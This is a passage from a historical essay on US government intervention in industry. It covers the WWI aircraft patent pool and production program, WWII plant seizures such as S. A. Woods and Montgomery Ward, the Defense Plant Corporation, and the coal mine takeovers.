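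The agreement began with 130 patents and covered airframes but not engines or instruments. Members could use each other's present and future patents free of charge, except those of Wright-Martin and Curtiss and any later invention that three arbitrators considered a major advance. If a company left the pool, its patents stayed in it. If the government gave one member's design to another member to build, the designer received 1 percent of the price, up to $50,000 for each model, although the members later dropped this rule.

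The companies had formally agreed to all this, but Charles Kettering of the Dayton-Wright Airplane Company, which joined a few months after the founders, told Senate investigators that his company had been "compelled to sign". Bittlingmayer also attributes the agreement's timing and modest royalties to the threat of government action.

### Did patents hold up production?

The government defended the pool by arguing that patent claims were injuring the industry. Bittlingmayer broadly accepts this, writing that some firms hesitated to take contracts because they feared infringement suits.

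In *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, Katznelson and Howells (2015) argue that aircraft makers faced no patent barrier in a market dominated by government orders, and that officials invented the problem to persuade Congress to authorize condemnation of the patents. They say the government could then use its power as the main buyer to get the patents cheaply. Their summary for Oxford University Press's blog, *How the US government invented and exploited the “patent troll” hold-up myth* (2014), points out that the Wrights licensed their patent early and never used their court victory to stop Curtiss from manufacturing. Katznelson (2018) later made a similar argument about several young industries, citing steep rises in patenting, investment, production and the number of new firms.

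They also consider the price unfair. They say the pool paid the Wright patent holder a royalty of about 1 percent, when Congress had treated 5 percent as fair for a patent owned by an enemy. *Patent Wars Sidebar*, which is sympathetic to this view, adds that European manufacturers typically paid more than 5 percent for aircraft patents and that the US military paid 18 percent on machine guns.

Matt Levy, a former patent counsel at a technology trade association, replied in Patent Progress' *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers’ Patent* (2015). He disputed the claim that the only evidence for Wright-Martin's ultimatum was two government letters. He cited a *New York Times* report of December 19, 1916, which warned that many firms might have to close and quoted Wright-Martin's president as saying that companies unable to pay $10,000 could not make good airplanes.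 Levy also cited a 1914 newspaper report that everyone in the industry was afraid to move.

Levy showed that the demand was real and alarmed small manufacturers, but not that any of them turned down an order because of it. Aircraft makers had some reason not to worry, since the 1910 law that government lawyers relied on to protect the Navy's radio suppliers would have covered them too. But that protection was doubtful, and government contracts usually included a clause passing the cost back to the manufacturer.

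After the pool settled the patent dispute in July 1917, most of a year passed before the factories delivered combat aircraft in any number. That delay is the best evidence that patents were not the main obstacle. The army's small prewar budgets are a simpler explanation for the industry's size. The pool still helped newcomers, because a car company with no aircraft patents to trade could now build airplanes for a known fee.

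### How the government directed the work

The Aircraft Production Board, under the car executive Howard Coffin, planned the program, and the Signal Corps signed the contracts. Another industrialist, Edward Deeds of Dayton, Ohio, joined the Signal Corps as a colonel and strongly influenced who received them.

The wartime planners tried to build aircraft the way Detroit built cars. A team of engineers assembled by the government designed the Liberty, a standard engine to be produced by several factories, including Ford's. Fisher Body and Willys-Overland, both from the car industry, also took on aircraft work. For the airplanes themselves, the planners relied heavily on European models such as the British De Havilland and Bristol.

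The approach looked promising at first. According to the military history website From Balloons to Drones, Dayton-Wright copied a European airplane by hand within three months and fitted it with a prototype Liberty engine. Mass production was much harder because the company lacked manufacturing experience and the necessary materials. The car executives had assumed that an airplane was about as complex as a car. Vander Meulen thinks that what he calls a fiasco happened mainly because assembly-line methods did not suit airframes.

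The government paid many companies on a cost-plus basis, covering their expenses and adding a percentage as profit. On experimental work at Dayton-Wright the rate was 12½ percent, so the company earned $1,000 on $8,000 of costs and $1,250 on $10,000. The Signal Corps had about 500 auditors in the factories to keep spending down, but if officials did not reject a proposed expense within a set number of days, the company could include it in its claim. The government also advanced working capital, bought $1.5 million of machinery for the Curtiss plant, and bought a factory that it leased to Wright-Martin.

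Lieutenant Colonel S. E. Wolff, the finance officer, told investigators that cost-plus contracts set no penalty for late delivery. If a company was badly managed, he said, the government could only cancel the contract or take over the plant. The government canceled many contracts but left the aircraft factories with their owners, which it did not do in several cases after 1940.

The government intervened more directly in the forests of the Pacific Northwest, where the army's Spruce Production Division, under Colonel Brice Disque, sent soldiers to cut the light, strong wood that aircraft frames required. Disque had authority to spend whatever the army would recover by selling the spruce. Some of the spruce went to waste at the aircraft makers. One witness claimed that Dayton-Wright scrapped 90 percent of its spruce, and the Standard Aircraft Corporation had bought 500,000 feet for orders that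 never came.

### What the factories delivered

By April 1918, a year after the United States entered the war, the government had ordered 22,000 Liberty engines and received 262. The army had 122 of them and the navy 140, according to the New Zealand Herald's *American Aircraft* (1918), which reported a Senate committee's findings. Manufacturers had shipped only four overseas.

Curtiss did better with training aircraft, of which it had shipped 2,553 by June 1918, than with combat aircraft. It had a contract for 2,000 Bristol fighters, but the first one, tested in January, would not fly. Witnesses disagreed about the reason. One blamed mistakes by Curtiss's engineers, another said the Liberty engine had spoiled a good airplane, and a third thought Curtiss could have adapted the design within four weeks.

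Dayton-Wright had orders for 1,000 De Havilland 4s, 3,000 De Havilland 9s, and trainers. It shipped its first ten airplanes after New Year's Day and about 90 in April. An executive at Fisher Body expected to ship 25 airplanes in July instead of 250. These counts stop in the middle of 1918, when output was still rising, so they understate what the program had delivered by the armistice. They still show that the program badly missed its original goal of winning control of the air before the army arrived.

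Government direction caused some of the delay. Standard Aircraft had produced nothing by late March because it lacked drawings, and Dayton-Wright spent six months trying to get information from the Signal Corps to finish its own drawings. By contrast, Wright-Martin built 2,500 Hispano-Suiza engines, a proven European design, between July 1917 and July 1918. One of its engineers told the inquiry that freedom from government interference had been an advantage. He had an interest in saying so, and the company had also supplied these engines to the French. Still, the comparison suggests that the planners would have received usable engines sooner if they had ordered more of a type already in production.

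On August 9, 1918, senators asked Secretary of War Newton Baker whether American forces abroad were flying any American-built combat airplanes. Baker said he did not know. The senators were also angry about a government publicity photograph labeled "Planes at an American aviation field". It showed French "Penguins", flightless training machines that beginners used for practice on the ground.

### The Hughes inquiry

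President Wilson had first asked Gutzon Borglum, an aviation enthusiast who later sculpted Mount Rushmore, to look into the program informally. Borglum accused Deeds of favoring his old business partners. In April 1918, an official committee gave Wilson a preliminary report that also found "inherent faults in the organization" (Committee on Aircraft Investigation, 1918). Wilson then asked Charles Evans Hughes, the Republican he had defeated in the 1916 presidential election, to investigate, and Attorney General Thomas Gregory joined him.

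The Government Printing Office abstract lists pages of allegations about waste. Employees and inspectors testified that the Curtiss plant had scrapped enough material for 550 airplanes, that the government had paid for some material three or four times, and that men slept under their desks. These are the witnesses' claims, not Hughes's findings, and some of the witnesses also suspected German sabotage.

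Hughes reported at the end of October 1918. He found no graft in the ordinary sense and traced the largest waste of the original appropriation to abandoning two types of airplane. According to a cable in the Press, *America at War* (1918), he recommended prosecuting three officers for dealing on the government's behalf with businesses in which they had interests. He also recommended a court-martial for Deeds, whom he accused of acting as a confidential adviser to former business associates. From Balloons to Drones notes that the army never held one. The inquiry cleared the civilian members of the Aircraft Production Board, and the newspaper editorial *Aircraft Report* concluded that the charge of graft had "almost vanished into thin air".

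Deeds's position was awkward even if he broke no law. He and Kettering had owned 120 acres of McCook Field, the army's aviation site in Dayton, and another officer testified that Deeds had directed him to acquire the site. Barnes (1921) defended Deeds and the army's chief signal officer in *The Vindication of Squier and Deeds*, but Deeds reprinted the article, so it is hardly neutral. The government needed people who understood manufacturing, and many of them came from companies that wanted its contracts.

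In a report on August 22, Senate investigators blamed delay, waste and a failure to adopt successful European aircraft. Six days later, Baker put John Ryan, who already directed aircraft production, in charge of the whole Air Service. The war ended about ten weeks after that.

### What became of the patent pool

Newspapers attacked the pool as an "aircraft trust" within weeks of its founding. Gregory cleared it in October 1917, but complaints about the $200 fee continued. The navy secretary again threatened condemnation, and the members cut the royalties by half, which reduced the total due on 10,000 aircraft to $1 million. Hughes also cleared the pool. An association official later claimed that the pool had survived at least twenty investigations by 1935.

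The members revised the agreement in 1928. By 1933 it had paid out $4.36 million in royalties. The Wright and Curtiss companies had each received their full $2 million, and other patent holders shared the remaining $360,000.

Patenting fell after 1917 and aircraft sales grew little for a decade, which leads Katznelson and Howells to suspect that the low royalties discouraged invention. They offer this only as a hypothesis, and there are other explanations. The end of the war removed the industry's main source of orders, cheap surplus aircraft came onto the market, and Congress, suspicious of an "Aircraft Trust", imposed contract rules that made military work unprofitable.

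In 1972 the Justice Department sued the association on similar grounds, arguing that companies had less reason to innovate if their rivals could use the results for free. The members agreed to dissolve the pool in 1975. Bittlingmayer thinks the government's case was weak, because the pool's new patents made up only 7.8 percent of all new aerospace patents between 1968 and 1972, and manufacturers' shares of the airliner market had changed greatly. Douglas, for example, had built none of the passenger aircraft US airlines were flying in 1932, 93 percent of them in 1944 and 27 percent in 1965.

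## American plant seizures during the Second World War, 1941–1945

In 1918 the US government left the aircraft companies with their owners, but in September it took over the gunmaker Smith & Wesson for defying the National War Labor Board. The company told the secretary of war that it had had unusually little labor trouble and saw no reason to adopt the board's "fantastic method" of dealing with employees, according to Utah Digital Newspapers' *Smith & Wesson Enter a Protest*.

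President Wilson was just as firm with workers. Machinists in Bridgeport, Connecticut, had struck over one of the board's wage awards. According to a Reuters report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, Wilson warned that unless they went back, the government would bar them from employment for a year and stop exempting them from the draft as war workers. Like Wilson's administration, President Franklin Roosevelt's later threatened to seize plants and draft strikers.

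### The legal basis

The Selective Training and Service Act of 1940, which set up the draft, also let the president seize a plant whose owner refused a compulsory order for military goods. *The Army and Industrial Manpower* (Fairchild and Grossman, 1959), an official Army history, names this act as the authority for the plant seizures of 1941.

The seizure statute was aimed at owners who refused government orders, so it fitted strikes poorly, since an owner facing a strike usually wanted to fill his orders and could not. On June 9, 1941, six months before the United States entered the war, Roosevelt took over North American Aviation's plant in Inglewood, California. He began the order by citing the unlimited national emergency he had proclaimed thirteen days earlier (Roosevelt (1941), in *Executive Order 8773*). He was relying on the powers of his office as well as on the statute.

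After Pearl Harbor, labor and industry leaders agreed that there would be no strikes or lockouts during the war. Roosevelt created a new National War Labor Board in January 1942 to settle disputes, but strikes continued. *When the US Army Invaded South Boston*, from the Boston history podcast HUB History, reports 1,200 strikes between December 1941 and June 1942, including 581 in war industries.

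The board's orders had little legal force. Chan Robles' *Presidential Theory of the Commander-in-Chiefship in World War II*, a reprinted constitutional commentary, explains that the courts would neither enforce nor review them. But if an employer refused to comply, the government could seize his business.

Congress gave the president clearer authority to seize plants in June 1943 with the War Labor Disputes Act (the Smith–Connally Act). Its sponsors wanted to keep war production going, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front*. Sharing History's *Smith-Connally and Montgomery Ward* recounts that Roosevelt vetoed the bill because he thought it would increase tension between workers and managers, but Congress overrode him.

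The act required the government to keep a seized plant's existing terms of employment, with a few exceptions. It also set the sixty-day deadline for returning a plant once production had recovered. Roosevelt's earlier orders had no such deadline. In his 1942 order for the S. A. Woods Machine Company, he said that he would end government control when he decided that private managers would run the plant "in a manner consistent with the war effort". An owner who kept fighting the government could therefore wait a long time to get the plant back.

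### How many businesses the government seized

Published totals of seizures depend on what the writer counts. Blackman, who wrote a book on presidential seizures, lists 71, but his list is not limited to the Second World War. Waxman and Weitzman, writing in Lawfare, count more than four dozen during that war, but they include only seizures over labor disputes and so leave out plants that the government took because they were badly run.

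A single order could also cover many businesses. In August 1944 machinists in the San Francisco area refused to work more than eight hours a day or 48 hours a week. The government seized five machine shops, and a few days later Roosevelt ordered the Navy to take 99 more, according to Papers Past's *Go-Slow Machine Shops*. A count of orders could record those 99 shops as one seizure. Montgomery Ward can count twice, because the Commerce Department and later the Army each took over parts of it in 1944. Robert Higgs of the Independent Institute made his own count from the list printed with the Supreme Court's steel decision.

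The Army and the Navy took over most of the plants discussed here, but civilian agencies also seized businesses. In March 1942, for instance, Roosevelt ordered the Office of Defense Transportation to take over a small railroad after a labor dispute (Roosevelt (1942), *Executive Order 9108*). Seizures usually followed a strike or an employer's refusal to accept a ruling. The Army held a group of Massachusetts tanneries for a few weeks and S. A. Woods for three years. It held Cleveland Graphite Bronze for about two months, until it believed that the company and its workers could cooperate again (Encyclopedia of Cleveland History, *Cleveland Graphite Bronze Seizure*).

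### North American Aviation and Air Associates

The strike at North American Aviation broke an agreement the union had made in mediation. After the Army took over the plant, the workers returned and production resumed. But draft boards in Los Angeles had already begun to reclassify the strikers as eligible for the draft. General Lewis Hershey, who directed the draft, then told boards across the country to cancel the deferments of workers whose strikes impeded the defense program. It is therefore hard to know how much the seizure itself did to end the strike.

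At Air Associates, a maker of aircraft parts in Bendix, New Jersey, the government's dispute was with management. The workers narrowly voted for the United Automobile Workers in June 1941. The company's president, F. Leroy Hill, repeatedly challenged the result and would not cooperate with the National Defense Mediation Board, the War Labor Board's predecessor. FEE, a free-market advocacy group, defends Hill, saying that the union had collected no more than 20 signatures among 650 workers when it demanded recognition, and that he offered an election when the law did not require him to. FEE's point about how the dispute began is fair, but it does not explain why Hill challenged the result after the union won.

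Strikes held up deliveries, and the Army Air Forces threatened to cancel the company's contracts, but officers found they could not quickly move the work elsewhere. After disorder and some damage at the plant, Roosevelt ordered its seizure on October 30 and authorized the use of troops. Time reported that 2,100 soldiers arrived with machine guns and fixed bayonets, more than three for each worker FEE counted. Colonel Roy Jones took charge the next morning. The Army rehired the workers "as Americans", regardless of which side they had taken, according to Utah Digital Newspapers' *As Army Takes Over Air Plant*.

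The Army soon had to deal with the company's weak finances too. The War and Navy Departments made advance payments on their contracts, and the company's main bank creditors agreed to easier terms. At the War Department's urging, the board reluctantly replaced Hill's management. The Army stayed out of the wage talks, partly to seem impartial and partly because the company and the union would have to live with any agreement after the Army left.

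The new president met with the union but was no more willing than Hill to accept its demands. On December 19, less than two weeks after Pearl Harbor, an adviser to the secretary of war recommended that the Army leave by the end of the month, with or without a settlement. The two sides signed a contract on December 26, and the Army left three days later.

The seizure had restored production and settled the labor dispute, but within three months the company was behind on its deliveries again. Fairchild and Grossman report that it improved only in April 1942, when Hill's old management team regained control. The team had handled the union badly but apparently knew how to run the factory.

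### The takeover of S. A. Woods, day by day

S. A. Woods, in South Boston, had made woodworking machinery for about 90 years before it also began to make artillery shells. In the spring of 1942 its union asked for a new contract with three terms the company would not accept: arbitration of all disputes under the contract, a procedure for changing the rates at which employees had to work, and "maintenance of membership". Under the last of these, anyone who belonged to the union when the contract began had to stay in it until the contract ended, or leave the job. Nonmembers did not have to join, although HUB History describes this as creating a union shop.

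The War Labor Board ordered the company to accept all three terms on August 1. Harry Dodge, the company's president, replied that the order was illegal and invited the board to sue him, but the board declined. Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson appealed to Dodge by telegram, and the governor of Massachusetts sent an official to persuade him, but Dodge still refused. The union did not strike, because the board had promised that the government would enforce the order. On August 18, with the shell plant in full production, the board referred the case to Roosevelt.

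The account of the takeover comes largely from *Industrialists in Olive Drab* by John Ohly, who worked on labor problems for the Army during the war. Both HUB History and the Army's historians use the book.

Roosevelt signed the order on Wednesday, August 19. He told the secretary of war to operate the plant, to use the company's existing contracts where necessary, and to hire a civilian adviser on labor relations. Shortly before 8 p.m., trucks carrying military police pulled up outside the factory. Major Ralph Gow, a former production manager at a private company, read his orders aloud at the gate. Soldiers nailed a copy of Roosevelt's order to the factory wall, and the night shift kept working.

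The Army generally wanted the existing managers to stay. In a later order for plants in Toledo, Roosevelt told the secretary of war to let the managers there keep running the business as far as possible. Dodge offered to cooperate if Gow took only the shell plant. After telephoning Washington, Gow limited the seizure that night to the shell plant and the company's records.

On Thursday the War Department reversed its decision and took the woodworking and electric-motor plants as well. Dodge called this "punitive", since the dispute did not involve those plants. Army officers began auditing the company's books beside the office staff, while electricians set up temporary offices. Sentries turned away about 25 workers whose identity card and badge numbers did not match, then let them in after company officials vouched for them.

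On Friday Gow told Dodge and his vice president to leave. Over the next few days his staff had to run a company whose owners would not help. They assured suppliers that the government would pay and told customers to expect their deliveries. Management ended the employees' group insurance, so Gow arranged health, accident and workers' compensation coverage himself. The government took over the payroll, and Gow put his own name on the company's bills and invoices. The company still demanded access to its records, and the government had to decide how to pay for the materials it had seized. Officers suspected that Dodge was preparing a claim for damages.

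The Army was now responsible for the contract terms that had caused the dispute, but its lawyers doubted that it could require federal employees to remain in a union or use federal money for a back-dated raise that the company had already agreed to. The government therefore might not be able to carry out the order it had seized the plant to enforce.

Dodge and his vice president owned a controlling interest, so the Army could not ask the directors for new managers as it had at Air Associates. In late September the Army decided to bring in another private firm, and it chose the Murray Company of Texas, which made cotton-processing machinery, after checking the company's labor record with the union. The government took the right to use the factory through a condemnation proceeding and rented the buildings and machinery to Murray. Murray received shell contracts like those of S. A. Woods and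 bought most of the materials on hand at cost. It also signed a union contract that included the War Labor Board's terms. The troops left by October 14, eight weeks after they had arrived.

The government's control lasted much longer. The Ordnance Department, which bought the Army's weapons, found cheaper shells elsewhere and repeatedly tried to end the contracts. But by then lumber companies were short of woodworking machines and spare parts, and Murray did not want to make them without the more profitable shell work. The War Department therefore kept buying shells it did not need, partly because closing the plant would have undermined the settlement it had imposed.

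The owners got the factory back at the end of August 1945. Dodge sued the government, and the company eventually received about $890,000. The War Department never again hired an outside company to run a plant it had seized.

### Brewster Aeronautical

The Navy took over the three plants of Brewster Aeronautical, an aircraft manufacturer, because it was dissatisfied with their output. Roosevelt ordered the plants returned in May 1942. *Under Private Operation* (Wanganui Chronicle, 1942), a New Zealand newspaper article, reports that he had found that private managers would run them in a way consistent with the war effort.

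This prediction about the managers did not show that production had recovered. The Navy's task also differed from the Army's at North American Aviation. Soldiers could reopen the gates and protect returning workers, but that would not improve how a company organized its production.

Replacing a factory's managers was simpler when the government already owned the factory. The Hudson Motor Car Company ran a $60 million ordnance plant in Detroit that belonged to the Navy. The Navy wanted a different operator, so it announced that Hudson would leave when its contract expired, according to Time's *Commando Raid*. The announcement astonished Hudson's executives. The Navy needed neither an emergency order nor any of the company's property.

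### Seizures that had little to do with munitions

From late 1943 the government also seized businesses that made almost nothing for the war. In November the Army took over 13 tanneries in and near Salem, Massachusetts, that processed leather for pocketbooks and other civilian goods. In February 1944 it took over seven textile mills in Fall River that supplied the civilian luxury trade.

The Salem strike grew out of a conflict between two unions. Some skilled workers had left one union to form their own, and they struck after the tanneries dismissed or laid off two of its members. The strikers ignored an order from the War Labor Board and a personal appeal from Roosevelt. When the Army reopened the tanneries on November 26, 82 percent of the workers came in. Ohly wrote in a memo that December that "the government doesn't care about the production of these plants as such". He thought the government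 wanted to show that nobody could defy the board.

The War Department had argued that a civilian agency should take over such businesses. The department also found it harder to stay impartial the longer it held a plant. When workers had defied the board, managers sometimes saw the seizure as a chance to dismiss strike leaders or weaken the union. When the owner had defied it, the union hoped to win more than the board had awarded. The board wrote its orders in general terms and expected the two sides to work out the details. If they could not agree, the Army had to decide what the orders meant in practice.

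The other threat, drafting strikers, became harder to use. In December 1943 Congress barred draft boards from calling men up because of their occupations, but the practice continued. A year later the government began to draft men who left essential jobs or did nonessential work. The Army took more than 12,000 of them, many unfit for service, and returned none to war industry. Army officers disliked using military service as a punishment.

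### The factories the government built

Most of the war's output came from private companies working under contract, often in factories the government had paid for. In the aircraft industry, the government had to pay because manufacturers feared that military orders might stop long before they had recovered the cost of new plants. In the summer of 1940 Congress also lowered the limit on their profits from 12 percent of cost to 8 percent, and the manufacturers refused to sign contracts. "Expansion of Aircraft Production," in *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, notes that by August, seven weeks after Congress had provided money for 4,000 planes, the War Department had contracts for only 33.

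Congress responded that October with better terms. It replaced the profit limit with a tax on excess profits and let companies write off new plants over five years instead of sixteen to twenty. Many firms and banks still found the risk too high.

Lawyers at the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a government lender, had designed a different approach. American Affairs' *When the Government Owned Factories* shows why it was needed with the example of an engine plant proposed for the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright. The government would have lent the company the plant's whole cost at 3 percent interest and recovered the money only through an $800 charge on each engine it bought. The charge would have repaid $9.6 million a year at the planned output of 12,000 engines. If orders stopped, repayments would stop too, but Curtiss-Wright would keep the plant. Clifford Durr, the lender's general counsel,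 thought this absurdly generous. The company still turned it down, in part because the charge could have raised its profit margin on paper above the legal limit.

Durr had suggested, a few weeks before that deal failed, that the government should own the factories it paid for and lease them to private operators, who could buy them after the war. Congress authorized this in June 1940, and a subsidiary called the Defense Plant Corporation carried it out. The government took the risk that a plant would be worthless in peacetime, while the operator took the risk of running it badly. This differed from seizure because both sides agreed to the terms in advance and the government did not take anyone's property.

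By the end of the war the corporation owned 10 to 12 percent of the country's industrial capacity. Its investments accounted for 96 percent of synthetic rubber production, 90 percent of magnesium and 71 percent of aircraft and aircraft engines. Air Associates, by comparison, had Army contracts worth about $1.4 million when the government sent in 2,100 soldiers.

Senator Robert Taft of Ohio criticized government ownership, warning that a corporation with such broad powers could enter almost any business without asking Congress. Jesse Jones, who controlled the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, insisted on negotiating large deals himself, which slowed the program before Pearl Harbor. American Affairs, which argues for similar public investment today, acknowledges both problems but considers the program a success. The production figures support that view, although they do not show how much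 companies would have built on their own if Congress had offered still better terms.

### The argument over the results

Fairchild and Grossman present seizure as a last resort that the Army often tried to avoid, and they report that strikers generally returned once the Army took control. As official historians they had reason to be kind to the Army, but they also reported its failures, as in their account of Air Associates. The quick returns are also believable because workers often had something to gain. When an employer had defied the board, seizure usually meant the union would get the terms it had won. Strikers who had defied the board risked prosecution or the draft.

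The historian Mark Wilson puts more weight on the hostility between business and government. In his book *Destructive Creation*, he describes them as "reluctant, contentious, and even bitter partners" (quoted in Duncan's 2017 review of the same title). Companies resented the paperwork, the canceled orders and the tax on their profits. Jaworski (2017), in another review of the same title, adds that the number of government inspectors and auditors in their plants grew during the war.

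Duncan thinks Wilson's evidence is more mixed than his argument suggests, since large firms also gained from new orders and tax loopholes. The seizures also had mixed effects, with some helping employers by breaking strikes over wages and others forcing them to accept union terms.

The Army's account and Wilson's are compatible, because the Army was mainly concerned with whether people went back to work, and Wilson with what owners thought of the government's methods. Both accounts fit S. A. Woods, where production never stopped and the owner never accepted the seizure. Unions gained members under the government's wartime labor policy, but Jaworski describes a later backlash in which their opponents won elections and new policies weakened the unions. Seizures were only part of the wartime policy, so they explain only some of the backlash.

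## Coal mines, railroads and Montgomery Ward, 1943–1947

The Army could reopen a struck factory by protecting the workers who wanted to return, but striking coal miners were harder to deal with. In April 1943, 500,000 coal miners stopped work. John L. Lewis, president of the United Mine Workers, told President Roosevelt that his men's working conditions were unfair and that the wartime no-strike pledge did not bind them, according to the National Archives' *You Can't Dig Coal With Bayonets* (2018).

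Lewis wanted a raise of $2 a day, but the National War Labor Board was capping wages under the "Little Steel formula" to stop wartime inflation. Lewis refused to let the board arbitrate, according to the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2018).

### Coal under the flag

On May 1 Roosevelt ordered Harold Ickes, the secretary of the interior, to take possession of coal mines where miners had struck or threatened to, and Ickes took most of the country's mines the same day. The owners' managers kept running them. In the Supreme Court case *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), Justice Hugo Black wrote that the government required mine officials to agree to act as its agents, fly the American flag, and put up placards reading "United States Property!"

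The Pewee Coal Company, which owned one of the mines, later sued over its losses, so the courts recorded how government control worked there. According to the U.S. Court of Claims' *Pewee Coal Co. v. United States* (1950), the government made the company's president its operating manager and told him to keep mining and selling coal. A later suit of the same name covered three periods of government control. The only government instructions it mentions concerned the flag, a notice of possession and some added fringe benefits.

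The seizure quickly ended the first strike but did not change the miners' pay, their managers or the wage ceiling. The miners struck again in June, and Ickes said that one week's stoppage had reduced coal output by 11 million tons. Time's *LABOR* reports that when an adviser suggested Ickes could become popular by crushing Lewis, he replied that his job was to get coal mined. By then Lewis had reduced his demand to $1.50 a day, and some owners were offering $1.

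The War Labor Board set its terms on June 18, and the miners rejected them. On June 23 Lewis sent them back to work until October 31, but only if the government stayed in control of the mines. According to the Dominion's *Coal Strike Off* (1943), he said they would be working for the government and not for the owners. Owners now risked another strike if they got their mines back. Roosevelt called the union leaders' conduct "intolerable" and insisted that the board's terms would stand. Congress passed the Smith–Connally Act on June 25, partly in response to the coal strikes.

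Ickes had returned Pewee's mine by mid-October, but new stoppages that month led Roosevelt (1943) to order a second seizure on November 1 in *Executive Order 9393*. Many miners still refused to work. The board eventually granted them $1.50 a day, the amount Lewis had asked for in June. Part of the dispute was over whether owners should pay miners for time spent traveling to the coal face. The government sided with the miners on this, and paying for more hours was easier to reconcile with a ceiling on wage rates than an open raise.

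The seizures kept coal moving between strikes and allowed more time for a settlement, but settling the dispute took more money. At Pewee, the stoppages ended while the government held the mine. Seizure had less effect elsewhere. In May 1945, Time reported, 72,000 hard-coal miners were on strike while the government held the mines of 363 companies.

The Independent Institute notes that the government also took over the railroads during the war because of a labor dispute. The legal basis differed from that for the coal mines. Congress had excluded disputes under the Railway Labor Act of 1926, which had its own procedures, from the War Labor Board's authority, and the 1916 law on transportation still allowed a wartime takeover. A railroad seizure therefore did not have to be a means of enforcing the board's orders, unlike the seizure of Montgomery Ward.

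### Montgomery Ward defies the labor board

Montgomery Ward sold about $596 million of goods in the year to January 1944, by catalog and through more than 600 stores. American farmers bought a fifth of their manufactured goods from it. The company's own factories made less than 2 percent of what it sold, but it had filed 35,466 applications for priority in getting scarce goods that it said were needed for the war effort.

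The dispute began in Chicago in 1942, after a union won the right to represent some of Montgomery Ward's employees. The War Labor Board ordered a contract with grievance arbitration, seniority rules and protection for union membership. Sewell Avery, the company's chairman, said he would accept it only if the president ordered him to. Roosevelt did, and the company signed a one-year contract that December.

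When the contract ran out, the company claimed that the union no longer represented a majority of the workers. The board told it to extend the contract while officials checked this, but Avery refused. According to the Seventh Circuit in *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* (1945), 5,500 people were on strike between April 12 and April 24, 1944. On April 23 Roosevelt asked both sides to follow the board's order until the workers could vote. The union went back to work, but the company refused again on April 25, and Roosevelt ordered the seizure that day.

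The ABA Journal's *April 8, 1952* describes the union as still on strike when the soldiers arrived. According to the court's chronology, the workers had already agreed to return, so the government seized the company mainly to make it obey the board.

The board had good reason to worry about defiance, because courts would not enforce its orders. It depended on employers and unions believing that the president would. Between January 1942 and October 1944, the board and its regional branches handled about 362,000 cases and referred only 31 to him. Its chairman later told the Seventh Circuit in an affidavit that the system could not survive if a company of Montgomery Ward's size defied it successfully. That is plausible, but the same argument would justify seizing almost any large company that disobeyed, whatever it sold.

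### Biddle's opinion and Avery's removal

Attorney General Francis Biddle gave Roosevelt a legal opinion three days before the order to seize Montgomery Ward. The Smith–Connally Act let the president seize a plant, mine or facility equipped for the "manufacture, production, or mining" of materials required or useful for the war effort. Biddle relied on the company's small output of aircraft parts, farmers' dependence on its supplies, and the priority ratings it had sought. He also warned that the strike could spread. Waxman and Weitzman point out that he reached his conclusion without examining the wording of the statute.

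Biddle also argued that, even without the statute, the president's combined constitutional powers in wartime let him take reasonable steps against nationwide labor disturbances that threatened to interfere seriously with the war. He reasoned that this power extended to businesses far from the fighting because a modern war depended on a stable civilian economy. The main limit was that the steps had to be reasonable, and Biddle did not explain who would decide that if the president and the owner disagreed.

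Secretary of War Henry Stimson did not want to send soldiers to do the work of shop clerks, but Roosevelt overruled him. On April 27 Biddle went to Avery's office and asked him to hand over the company's books, but Avery refused. Wayne Taylor, the under secretary of commerce, then suggested that Avery call his staff together and ask them to cooperate. Avery said he would do the opposite and added, "To hell with the government." Biddle said, "Take him out!" This is Biddle's own version, from memoirs excerpted in American Heritage's *The Perils Of An Attorney General* (2026). He still thought the seizure essential but regretted that it had been "unnecessarily melodramatic". He believed the photograph of two soldiers carrying Avery out won Avery more sympathy than any argument could.

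A Gallup poll published on May 6 found that about 60 percent of Americans thought the seizure was a mistake. Members of Congress attacked Biddle's opinion, and both houses investigated. The government held Avery's office, but it had little control over his business because he could still manage most of the company's affairs by telephone. At S. A. Woods in 1942, by contrast, the Army had taken over the company's daily operations.

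The government gave up control less than two weeks after taking it. The union won an election on May 9 by a substantial majority, which removed Avery's stated objection. The board ordered the old contract continued, but the company still did not sign a new one.

The government had less trouble with a Montgomery Ward factory in Springfield, Illinois, which it held from May 21, 1944, to July 2, 1945. The plant normally made farm equipment, but part of it was making carburetors, propellers and gun mounts for military aircraft, which fit the ordinary meaning of "production."

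### The second seizure and the split courts

Montgomery Ward had also refused War Labor Board orders in several other cities. On December 9, 1944, its workers in Detroit went on strike, and 200 local unions promised to support them. On December 27 Roosevelt ordered the secretary of war to take over the company's properties in nine cities from Jamaica, New York, to Portland, Oregon, including its Chicago headquarters. The Army moved in the next day. This time the government immediately asked a federal court to declare the seizure lawful and stop the company from interfering.

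The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ruled against the government in *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* on January 27, 1945. Judge Philip Sullivan checked several dictionaries and found no definition of "production" that included distribution. Congress had named the kinds of facility the president could take, and Sullivan thought it would have mentioned shops and warehouses if it had meant to include them.

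Sullivan also rejected the claim that the president could seize Montgomery Ward without a statute. He wrote that a president could take private property in an emergency too urgent to wait for Congress, and gave the 1943 coal seizure as an example. But Montgomery Ward was far from any fighting, and the armed forces were well supplied as far as he knew. He did not consider it an immediate danger that a labor dispute might someday delay some goods.

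Sullivan put his ruling on hold during the appeal, so the Army stayed. The Supreme Court declined to take the case ahead of the Seventh Circuit, which then reversed Sullivan's ruling two to one. Judge Evan Evans noted that an earlier labor law, the Fair Labor Standards Act, defined "produced" to include handling and transporting goods. The Smith–Connally Act referred to that law, so he gave the word the same meaning in both. He also cited against the company its own applications, in which it had stressed how much war workers and farmers needed its merchandise.

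Evans added that children who collected waste paper and people who sold war bonds were engaged in production too. On that reading, the word "production" hardly limited the president. Sullivan's interpretation fits the seizure clause better, because Congress had written the earlier definition to decide which workers a wage law protected, and a broad definition there did not let the government take anyone's property. Waxman and Weitzman nevertheless think the government would probably have won on the statute in the Supreme Court.

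The appeals court did not rule on Biddle's theory that the president could seize the properties without a statute. The Supreme Court did not decide that question or whether the statute authorized the seizure, because the government returned the properties at 11:59 p.m. on October 18, 1945. On November 5, in *Montgomery Ward & Co. v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court set aside the appeals court's judgment and ordered the case dismissed as moot.

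### Truman's seizures and the government's coal contract

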